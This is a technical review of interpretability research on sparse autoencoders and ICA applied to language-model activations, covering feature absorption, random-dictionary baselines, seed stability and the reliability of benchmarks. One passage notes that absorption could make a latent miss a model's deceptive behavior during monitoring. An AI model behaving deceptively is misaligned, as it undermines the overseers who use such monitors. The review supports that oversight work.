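A sparse code can also misrepresent concepts when one contains another. In feature splitting, a general concept breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an autoencoder with one latent for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a lower-case l. Both are easy to understand, and for some purposes two latents may be more useful than one.

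Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 was active on "short" and its variants, and also carried the information about their first letter.

The sparsity requirement explains this. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + t, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is a perpendicular direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short".

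| Code for "short" | Active latents | Sum of values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom for s, one for t | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A single atom along s + t | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Merging the "short" direction with the "starts with S" direction loses no information, because "short" always begins with S. The merge lowers an L1 penalty by about 30%, and in a TopK autoencoder it frees one of the k places for another latent. The S latent still fires on other words but no longer on "short", and its top examples would never show this gap.

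The real latents behaved similarly. The atom of latent 1085 had about a fifth as much of the S direction as the atom of latent 6510, but latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing latent 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues took the S direction out of its atom beforehand, removing the latent had little effect.

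They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, and changing the number of latents or the sparsity did not remove it. This is a serious weakness for anyone monitoring a model for something such as deceptive behavior, since the latent could fail to activate in exactly the cases that matter.

Matryoshka training is the best-known remedy. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents whose first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents each also had to reconstruct the input on their own. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later, the S latent has to be active on "short", because the smallest dictionary has no other latent for the first letter.

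The table compares this method with ordinary BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, at an average of 40 active latents.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Training took about 50% longer. The latents of both types were about equally easy for a language model to describe, so the gain is that each latent covers its concept more completely. According to Shi and colleagues, absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow in SAEBench, a standard set of tests, except with Matryoshka.

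### Stable cues and dense variation

A different argument, from January 2026, concerns concepts that take many forms. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, consider a behavior such as step-by-step reasoning, which varies from text to text but often comes with a fixed cue such as the word "wait". They model the activation as

h = a·v + b·g

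where v is the direction of the cue and g is random Gaussian variation spread evenly over m other perpendicular directions, with an average squared length of 1. To isolate the effect of sparsity, they assume that the dictionary already has an atom for every one of these directions.

Let a = b = 1 and use an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4, so that soft-thresholding subtracts 0.2. The cue keeps a value of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. If m = 100, each of the other coordinates typically has a size of about 0.1, and most of them fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length that survives in those directions is at most

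b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√m / (2b)

This is 5% for m = 100 and less than 0.01% for m = 400. The cue and the variation were equally large at first, but the code retains almost only the cue.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. In the same example, a code with ten active latents would use one for the cue and nine for the variation. If it keeps the coordinates with the largest absolute values, those nine hold about 40% of the variation on average when m = 100 and about 16% when m = 400. TopK also suppresses the variation, but more gradually than L1.

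Ma and colleagues tested latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of these latents became active when a few of the words most associated with them were inserted into text without any reasoning. For each of the rest, a language model wrote texts unrelated to reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. No latent met all of their criteria for representing reasoning itself.

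These experiments are good evidence that activity on reasoning text isn't enough to justify labeling a latent "reasoning". They don't show that the suppression in the formula is the cause, since a latent might respond to "wait" because "wait" is a common word with its own direction. The model also assumes that the variation is Gaussian and therefore has no recurring patterns. If some kinds of reasoning step recur, a trained dictionary could give them their own atoms. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as simplified and use it mainly to motivate their tests.

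### Variants in current use

Recent releases still use plain TopK. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, has TopK autoencoders for every layer of seven models, with k set to 50 or 100 and up to 128,000 latents. It uses Gao and colleagues' AuxK loss with the same weight of 1/32 and reports almost no dead latents. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a release for a newer Qwen model, also uses TopK with k = 50. These values of k are well below 200, though the right number may differ between models and layers.

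Google DeepMind (2025) took a different approach with Gemma Scope 2, released on December 19, 2025, which combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. Researchers used it widely in 2026, including for the main results of *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) chose JumpReLU because it reconstructed activations slightly better and let them directly penalize latents that are active too often. Their penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target number of active latents, which gives JumpReLU some of TopK's control over how many latents are active.

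BatchTopK is common in research. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it throughout, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with ReLU, JumpReLU and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into interpretable parts and now prioritizes work with nearer-term uses in AI safety.

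## Sparse autoencoders with random dictionaries

A latent is zero for most inputs, so anyone describing it has only a few inputs to account for. Some of the readability of sparse autoencoders may therefore come from sparsity rather than from the atoms that training finds. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of sparsity and learned atoms in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features, then trained others on language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values.

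### Known features in artificial data

The artificial data mentioned earlier have 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. Every autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data.

In the easier version, all features are equally frequent. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none. In the harder version, the most frequent features appear in about 1 in 16 inputs and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features. The others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

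Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because fixing the number of active latents leaves fewer other ways to reduce the error during training. The task is also close to the limit of what is possible. By the rule of thumb from compressed sensing, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes roughly 20 × log(3,200/20) ≈ 101 dimensions, and the data have 100. It might be hard to tell which features were active even if all their directions were known.

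### Why the error can be low when the atoms are wrong

In the harder version, a few frequent features account for most of the variance. Feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features supply about 55% of all activations. The rarest 2,000 features together supply about 2%, so an autoencoder that misses them loses very little explained variance.

That can't account for the result on the easier version, where BatchTopK explained 67% of the variance with almost no correct atoms. The size of the dictionary matters there. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, so a single random atom can account for 0.34² ≈ 12% of its squared length. If each further atom removed 12% of what remained, 20 atoms would account for 1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%. An encoder that picks all its atoms in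 one pass will do worse, but 20 atoms chosen separately for each input can still describe a great variety of vectors, and training can improve the atoms by pointing them at common mixtures of features.

Reconstruction still has some value as a guide. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types of autoencoder on SynthSAEBench, which consists of artificial data with correlated features. With 20 active latents, TopK explained the most variance (90%) and had the highest average cosine between the true features and their closest atoms (0.64). Matryoshka came last on both measures, with 77% and 0.31, and the other two were in the same order on both. Ranking the autoencoders by reconstruction therefore gave the correct order here, although 77% would look respectable on a real model.

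### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 latents for the 2,304 activation dimensions. They repeated the main tests on layer 19 and on Llama-3-8B. In these tests, they compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions.

In the frozen decoder, the atoms are fixed random directions, and training adjusts only the encoder. In the soft-frozen decoder, the atoms start out random and can move, but whenever an atom's cosine with its starting direction drops below 0.8, the program moves the atom back until the cosine is 0.8. In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent is active stay random, and training adjusts the atoms and the activation thresholds.

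The comparison used four measures, including explained variance, which is defined as before. For the interpretability score, a language model reads a description of a latent and judges which of 100 texts activate it, where half of the texts do. Sparse probing uses the single latent that best separates a concept, such as a profession or a programming language.

The fourth measure, causal editing, replaces some latent values in a sentence about Paris with values from Tokyo. After the edit, the model should place Paris in Japan but still have people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended attribute and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

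The table shows three of the measures for BatchTopK on layer 12, with an average of 160 active latents.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability according to the abstract (0.88 in the body of the paper), against 0.90 for full training. The abstract also gives 0.69 for the frozen decoder against 0.72 for full training on probing, and 0.73 for the soft-frozen decoder against 0.72 on editing, so no single restricted version achieved all the quoted results. The truly random dictionary did well on probing but lost a third of the explained variance and most of the ability to edit.

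TopK's success on artificial data didn't carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions came about as close to its fully trained version as the restricted versions of BatchTopK and JumpReLU came to theirs.

### How much the scores can distinguish

Guessing gives 0.5 on both interpretability and probing, so probing scores of 0.69 and 0.72 are 0.19 and 0.22 above chance, which is still a small difference. The reconstruction gap looks larger when measured by error. The soft-frozen decoder leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8% for the fully trained autoencoder, so soft-freezing raises the error by about 45%.

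Across models, layers and restricted versions, full training had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for most of these results. However, each comparison rests on only three training runs, and the advantages are often smaller than one would expect if the scores measured how well an autoencoder had found a model's features. Small gaps are also hard to interpret because some standard scores vary considerably when researchers rerun them on the same autoencoder, as Chanin reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*.

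The editing test could hardly distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones on layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, where every autoencoder scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 for the intended attribute and 1 for leaving the others alone. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but it still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 after full training. The test was more informative on layer 12 of Gemma, where the random dictionary kept only about a quarter of the gain over 0.5.

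The other two measures depend mainly on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both the frozen and the soft-frozen decoder are paired with a fully trained encoder. Their good scores show that latents can be easy to describe even if their atoms are poor, so a good score doesn't mean that the atoms will work well for steering a model. Because the encoder is trained, the scores also don't show that random activity is easy to describe.

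The frozen encoder tests that more directly. About 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, far fewer than an average near 0.9 would suggest. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance. A plausible reason, given by Korznikov and colleagues, is that some of the tens of thousands of random latents will correlate with almost any concept, and probing picks the best one.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

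A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction sounds as if an atom has barely moved. But an atom of length 1 at this limit has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. In 2,304 dimensions, a feature is nearly perpendicular to almost every random direction, so training can give an atom a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature. Without training, the closest of 73,728 random atoms would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

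Korznikov and colleagues defend the baseline with a different calculation. Only a tiny fraction of all directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given starting direction. Even with 73,728 starting directions, the chance that a given feature is that close to any of them is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. So the soft-frozen decoder almost certainly has no atom that points along a given feature, but it can still have many atoms that point partly toward it.

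The paper's experiments with stricter limits help settle how much this partial freedom matters. The table shows the same BatchTopK setting as before. "Largest learned part" means the length of the component that training can choose.

| Lowest cosine with the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
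| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing change little between 0.80 and 0.95. But at the last step, allowing a learned part of just 0.31 raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and editing from 0.56 to 0.68. Much of the soft-frozen decoder's success on these two measures therefore comes from what its atoms have learned, so calling it random is misleading. Probing does not show this pattern, so the criticism of probing still holds.

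(The frozen decoder in the earlier table explained 0.57 of the variance, not 0.43, because its random atoms followed the covariance of the activations. Even that dictionary contained some information about the data.)

Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because of what they observed in ordinary training. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most atoms were still close to their starting directions. They suspect that autoencoders reduce the error mainly through small adjustments to random atoms. However, atoms can keep changing after the error levels off. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the atoms of different training runs kept becoming more alike for over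 1,000 epochs.

The conclusion of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has become more cautious since February. The first abstract said that current sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 version concludes only that current metrics can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, a claim the evidence supports much better. Other researchers have adopted random controls. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) applies them to attempts to stop language models from revealing personal data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a frozen decoder on satellite data, where trained dictionaries reconstruct clearly better.

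### Random language models

One can also randomize the language model and train the autoencoder normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, then trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on the activations. They kept the trained word embeddings in one version and randomized them too in another.

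To score a latent, a language model read a description of it and judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated it. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but the random version scored lower in the smallest. The latter result agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

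As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the random models did well because they normally receive the same vector whenever a word such as "dog" occurs. An autoencoder can then learn a latent for "dog", which is very easy to describe. Consistent with this, the latents of random models responded to only one or a few tokens each, at every layer, while in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

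A high interpretability score can come from the vocabulary alone. However, the wider range of tokens for latents from trained models suggests that those latents are less trivial. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract latents are as well as how easy they are to describe. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring method.

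### How many latents recur in another training run

If latents correspond to features of the model, autoencoders trained from different random starting weights should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

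They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners, once for the atoms and once for the encoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. Across nine training runs, about 35% of the latents in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%.

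Larger dictionaries had less overlap and longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity.

These numbers seem to count against the idea that each model has one true list of features, but they are far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of this layer, the closest of 32,768 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given atom, so random dictionaries would share no atoms.

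The shared latents are also evidence against the suspicion that atoms barely move. If two atoms start from unrelated directions, learn the same thing, and each keep a cosine of 0.8 with their start, the learned parts contribute only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the cosine between them. For that cosine to reach 0.7, each learned part must have a length of at least √0.7 ≈ 0.84, so each atom's cosine with its start can be at most about 0.55. The atoms of shared latents must therefore have moved well past the soft-frozen limit. But Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Korznikov and colleagues, so atoms in the shorter runs may have moved less.

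Some latents that appear in only one run are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but any single run misses some interpretable latents.

### Unstable atoms in a stable subspace

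*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that suggests what happens to the latents that don't recur. The researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2, and also compared other types of autoencoder. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs have an atom whose cosine similarity to the latent's own atom is 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% do.

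| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

In this comparison, the L1 autoencoder, the oldest design, gave the most consistent results across runs but the worst reconstructions. Consistency alone can't show which type of autoencoder is closest to the truth, since a method could produce the same error in every run. For TopK, more training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

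The unstable latents mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than the stable ones. Removing them did little damage, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. The descriptions of unstable latents were often about spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

The unstable atoms differed from run to run but spanned much the same subspace. Word vectors have a similar problem, since training determines their space but not its axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data by placing 20 of 100 features in a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run, but described the plane with different atoms each time. The same may happen in GPT-2, though the experiment doesn't prove that all unstable latents arise this way.

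The share of stable latents also distinguished trained models from random ones. It fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, although the descriptions could still score highly.

### Removing the same latent in two autoencoders

Two atoms can point the same way while their latents are active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared latents by their effects on the model's output. For the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li removed one latent's contribution at a given layer, recorded how the output changed, and repeated this with the matching latent from another training run. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

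At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many latents. When the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder, none of the 3,200 pairs in any of the three settings passed.

That zero follows almost entirely from geometry. If the later layers preserved distances, a pair could pass only if its two removed contributions had a cosine of at least √0.75 ≈ 0.87, and no random atom comes that close to a trained one. A frozen decoder therefore can't pass this test, although it can do well on probing. But passing shows only that an effect is repeatable, not that people can interpret it. Li also wanted to check whether matched latents would get the same name in both autoencoders, but could name too few latents with the available object labels to tell.

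## ICA Lens on three language models

Training sparse autoencoders for a whole language model takes a lot of computation. Gemma Scope, a collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains hundreds of them, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. In *ICA Lens*, published in June 2026, Sida Liu and Feijiang Han argue that independent component analysis (ICA) can find many readable directions from only a million tokens per layer. They think researchers have underrated ICA because of poor fits, such as the baseline that Cunningham and colleagues computed with a general-purpose program.

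Liu and Han analyzed GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They fitted ICA separately to each layer's residual stream activations at a million random positions in a sample of the Pile. They also fitted it to each model's token embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before any context is added.

### Getting FastICA to converge

FastICA starts by whitening the data, which depends on their covariance. In a language model, a few tokens have activations far longer than the rest. A vector's effect on the covariance grows with the square of its length, so one 100 times as long as usual counts as much as 10,000 ordinary ones. Liu and Han therefore divide each activation by its length before centering and whitening. This row normalization keeps only the direction of each activation.

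Liu and Han also changed the convergence rule. After each update, FastICA measures how far each component's direction has turned, as 1 minus the absolute cosine between the old and new directions. The usual rule requires this number to be below a threshold for every component, so one oscillating component can make a layer fail even if all the others have settled. Liu and Han set the threshold at 10⁻⁴, a turn of about 0.8°. If a layer fails the usual rule within the allowed number of iterations, they still accept it when the 95th percentile of these numbers is below the threshold. They keep the components that are not below the threshold but flag them as unstable. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so up to 38 components in a layer can be unstable.

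If a layer fails this rule too, the program halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed with a million activations.

| Rule | Raw activations | Normalized activations |
|---|---|---|
| Every component settled | 2 | 8 |
| Every component settled, or at least 95% | 6 | 10 |

Most of the improvement from 2 layers to 10 comes from normalization. The looser rule keeps a few lagging components from disqualifying the others, but it doesn't make any component better.

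Convergence also doesn't show that the axes are right. Nine normalized layers passed the strict rule with only 1,000 activations, one more than with a million, although 1,000 vectors are far too few to determine 768 axes reliably. Even a million may be too few for the larger models. Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would require at least 2,304² ≈ 5.3 million samples under Han and Zhang's result for varimax, though FastICA uses a different score and may need fewer. Liu and Han don't compare fits from different random starts, a check that helped Musil and Mareček tell meaningful components from noise.

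*ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* (2026), a later release by Liu and Han, includes all 2,304 components for each of the model's 26 layers. It lists 50 iterations for every layer but gives no convergence figures, so a user can't tell from the summary which components had converged. Liu has also released a fit for the larger Qwen 3.5 9B.

### Heavy tails and short contexts

To check that the fits had found non-Gaussian directions, Liu and Han projected the normalized activations onto three sets of directions and measured the excess kurtosis of each projection. Random directions gave values close to zero, as a Gaussian would. The atoms of public sparse autoencoders gave clearly higher values, and the ICA directions gave the highest. This order held in all three models.

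ICA selects directions for being non-Gaussian, so their high kurtosis mainly confirms that the fits worked. The result for autoencoders is more informative, because their atoms were not trained to have heavy tails. It suggests that the objectives of the two methods partly overlap.

However, the comparison between ICA and the autoencoders is uneven. Each ICA component has one direction for reading its score from an activation and another for writing it back. The reading direction is perpendicular to the writing directions of all the other components, so the score excludes their contributions. Liu and Han used the reading directions for ICA but the atoms, which are writing directions, for the autoencoders. A projection onto an atom also picks up every overlapping feature, which makes it look more Gaussian. The latent's own activity is zero for most tokens, so it would probably have a much higher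 kurtosis.

Liu and Han then measured how much text each component needs. For each component, they took the examples, usually about 20, on which it was at least half as strong as at its maximum. They ran the model on only the last token of each example, then the last two, and so on up to 11, until the component was again among the 15 strongest and had the right sign. The average length needed is the component's "effective receptive field".

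In early layers, most components depended on only one or two tokens. Later layers had more components that depended on longer contexts, but many still responded to single tokens. Components that depended on the longest contexts were often most common in the middle layers.

Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context. The rank correlation was between −0.41 and −0.50, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, a component for the word "after" had a kurtosis of 298 and needed only that word. A Gemma component for references back to one of two recently mentioned alternatives had a kurtosis of 9.8 and needed 8.6 tokens on average. One exception, a Qwen component for a memorized string in code, had a kurtosis of 184 but often couldn't be recovered from 11 tokens.

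This may explain why Cunningham and colleagues found that latents with heavier tails had slightly higher interpretability scores, since a component that responds to one word is easy to describe from its top examples. The same pattern means that a search for heavy tails will tend to favor word detectors over components for broader ideas.

### Labeling 150 components

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model, including some from the token embeddings. Expert annotators labeled the side of each component that had the strongest example. They looked at strong, middling and near-zero examples, proposed a label, and tested it by writing sentences that should or should not activate the component. They revised the label until it correctly predicted which sentences activated the component.

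For example, the "after" component scored −22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" and −1.0 when "after" was replaced with "when". The sign is arbitrary. A component for video-game language scored 21.5 on tactical advice to a team of players and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about leaving a dinner.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
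| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label. A second expert then wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. Many of the revised labels were narrower than the originals. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" was revised to refer to the period at the end of a title in a list of references.

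The sample excluded unconverged components, but these make up at most 5% of an accepted layer. Even if all of them were meaningless, including them would lower the share of components with a label only from 95% to about 90%.

A more important limitation is that nobody labeled autoencoder latents, principal components or random directions in the same way. An annotator who can keep revising a label may find a workable description for many kinds of direction, so the audit shows that ICA components are usually describable, but not that they are easier to describe than autoencoder latents. The second expert also saw the original labels, and the audit included no false labels to test whether the expert would reject them.

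Fifty-four components responded mainly to particular words, and 11 to features of spelling or form, such as the letter B. These are weak evidence that ICA reveals what a model has learned, because Heap and colleagues found easily described token detectors even in models with random weights. The 45 components that responded to sentence structure, topic, position or distant context are more interesting. One in GPT-2 Small responded when a text referred to a spokesperson, and one in Gemma responded to discussions of immigration policy.

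Liu and Han also used the labels to interpret single tokens. In one paragraph, the word "bank" appeared twice as a financial institution and twice as the edge of a river. GPT-2 Small's embedding components were the same for all four occurrences. In later layers, the first financial "bank" activated components for finance and investment, while "sitting on the grassy bank" activated components for water and body movement. The last "bank", which meant a river's edge, still had financial components among its strongest, because the preceding text mentioned "counters, accounts, and vaults" and the river was mentioned only afterwards.

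In Qwen's token embeddings, "king" and "queen" shared a component for royalty, and "queen" also had strong components for women and for the letter Q. The strongest components of "king" did not include one for men. The two vectors therefore differ in more than gender, contrary to what the usual word-vector analogy suggests.

### Probing with a few components

Liu and Han tested sparse probing on eight text datasets from SAEBench and averaged the results over two layers of each model. They split every ICA component into a positive and a negative half so that a classifier could use either half alone. ICA scored about as well as public sparse autoencoders and better than both PCA and ITDA, a less compute-intensive kind of sparse coding. On one layer of Gemma, it also outperformed Matryoshka autoencoders restricted to a small part of their dictionaries, so having few features doesn't by itself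 explain ICA's good results.

Matching an autoencoder on this test is a modest achievement. In a May 2026 audit of SAEBench, Chanin probed five latents of a Gemma autoencoder and obtained an accuracy of 0.858. An autoencoder with random weights and the same average number of active latents reached 0.744, so training added only about 0.11. Still, ICA's result shows that Cunningham and colleagues' baseline is not a good guide to what ICA can do.

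### Targeted probe perturbation

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced targeted probe perturbation to test whether a few components contain a concept and little else.

Suppose the texts are short biographies of people in four professions. The researcher first trains a linear probe for each profession to distinguish it from the others. For nurses, the test then ranks every latent by

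(d · p) × (average activity for nurses − average activity for others)

where d is the latent's atom and p is the direction that the nurse probe uses. A latent ranks highly if it is more active for nurses and its atom pushes the probe toward "nurse". The test sets the top N latents to zero and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. The score is the loss for the nurse probe minus the average loss for the other three, averaged over all the professions in turn.

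If the nurse probe falls from 95% to 70% and the others fall from 95% to 93%, the result for nurses is 25 − 2 = 23 points, or 0.23. The result is zero if all four probes fall by the same amount or if none of them changes.

Liu and Han found that ICA scored higher than public autoencoders in all three models when N was small or moderate. Removing a few components sharply reduced the accuracy of the intended probe and had little effect on the others. With larger N, the autoencoders caught up and sometimes did better. Liu and Han attribute this to the small number of ICA components on their project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* (2026). In GPT-2 Small, 768 components make 1,536 halves, so removing 500 halves affects about a third of the representation, while removing 500 latents from an autoencoder with 16,384 affects only 3%.

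Dictionary size may also explain ICA's lead at small N. A large autoencoder can split a concept among many narrow latents, so removing ten of them leaves most of the concept in place. ICA's broader components are an advantage for someone who wants to edit a model by changing a few directions.

The score may also favor dense codes. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) unexpectedly found higher perturbation scores for autoencoders with more than 400 active latents than for those with the usual 20 to 200. They suspect that very sparse codes force several concepts into one latent. Nearly every ICA component has a nonzero score for every token, so a full set has 768 active values in GPT-2 Small and 2,304 in Gemma. Comparing ICA with much denser autoencoders would show how much of its lead comes from density.

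### Chanin's audit

Chanin tested six of SAEBench's measures by rerunning them on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracking them during training, and comparing them with the true answer in artificial data.

The table shows the results for targeted probe perturbation. The mean score is for a Gemma autoencoder with 65,000 latents. The variation columns give the standard deviation over five reruns as a percentage of the mean, for that autoencoder and for one on GPT-2 Small. The last column shows how many of four other Gemma autoencoders improved as training continued.

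| Latents removed | Mean score, Gemma | Variation, Gemma | Variation, GPT-2 Small | Improved with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 19% | 29% | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 39% | 14% | 4 of 4 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 36% | 3.5% | 3 of 4 |
| 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 7.3% | 0 of 4 |
| 100 | 0.157 | 14% | 6.0% | 0 of 4 |
| 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0 of 4 |

The score is therefore noisy at the small values of N where ICA does best. Two single runs on Gemma with N = 50 must differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable by Chanin's rule, and the mean score is only 0.094. At large N the score is steadier, but it falls as the autoencoder trains.

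ICA's lead is probably not just noise, because it appeared in all three models and was averaged over two layers and two datasets. At N = 20 and 50, reruns also varied much less on GPT-2 Small than on Gemma. The greater concern is that a higher score may not mean better features.

The results on artificial data are confusing. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on data with known features and compared the perturbation score with how closely the atoms matched the true directions. The rank correlation was −0.03 at N = 10 but 0.60 at N = 500, the setting at which the score had fallen during training on Gemma. It rose to 0.71 when the test used rare features that the autoencoders had no room for. At every N Chanin reports, autoencoders whose latents were active at the right times tended to score lower.

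The 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues found that the score rises during training, even with up to 50 latents removed. The two results may be compatible, since the score could rise quickly at first and then slowly decline. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about 200 million tokens and saw most of the increase early in training, while Chanin trained on 1.5 billion and measured the trend only after the first 100 million.

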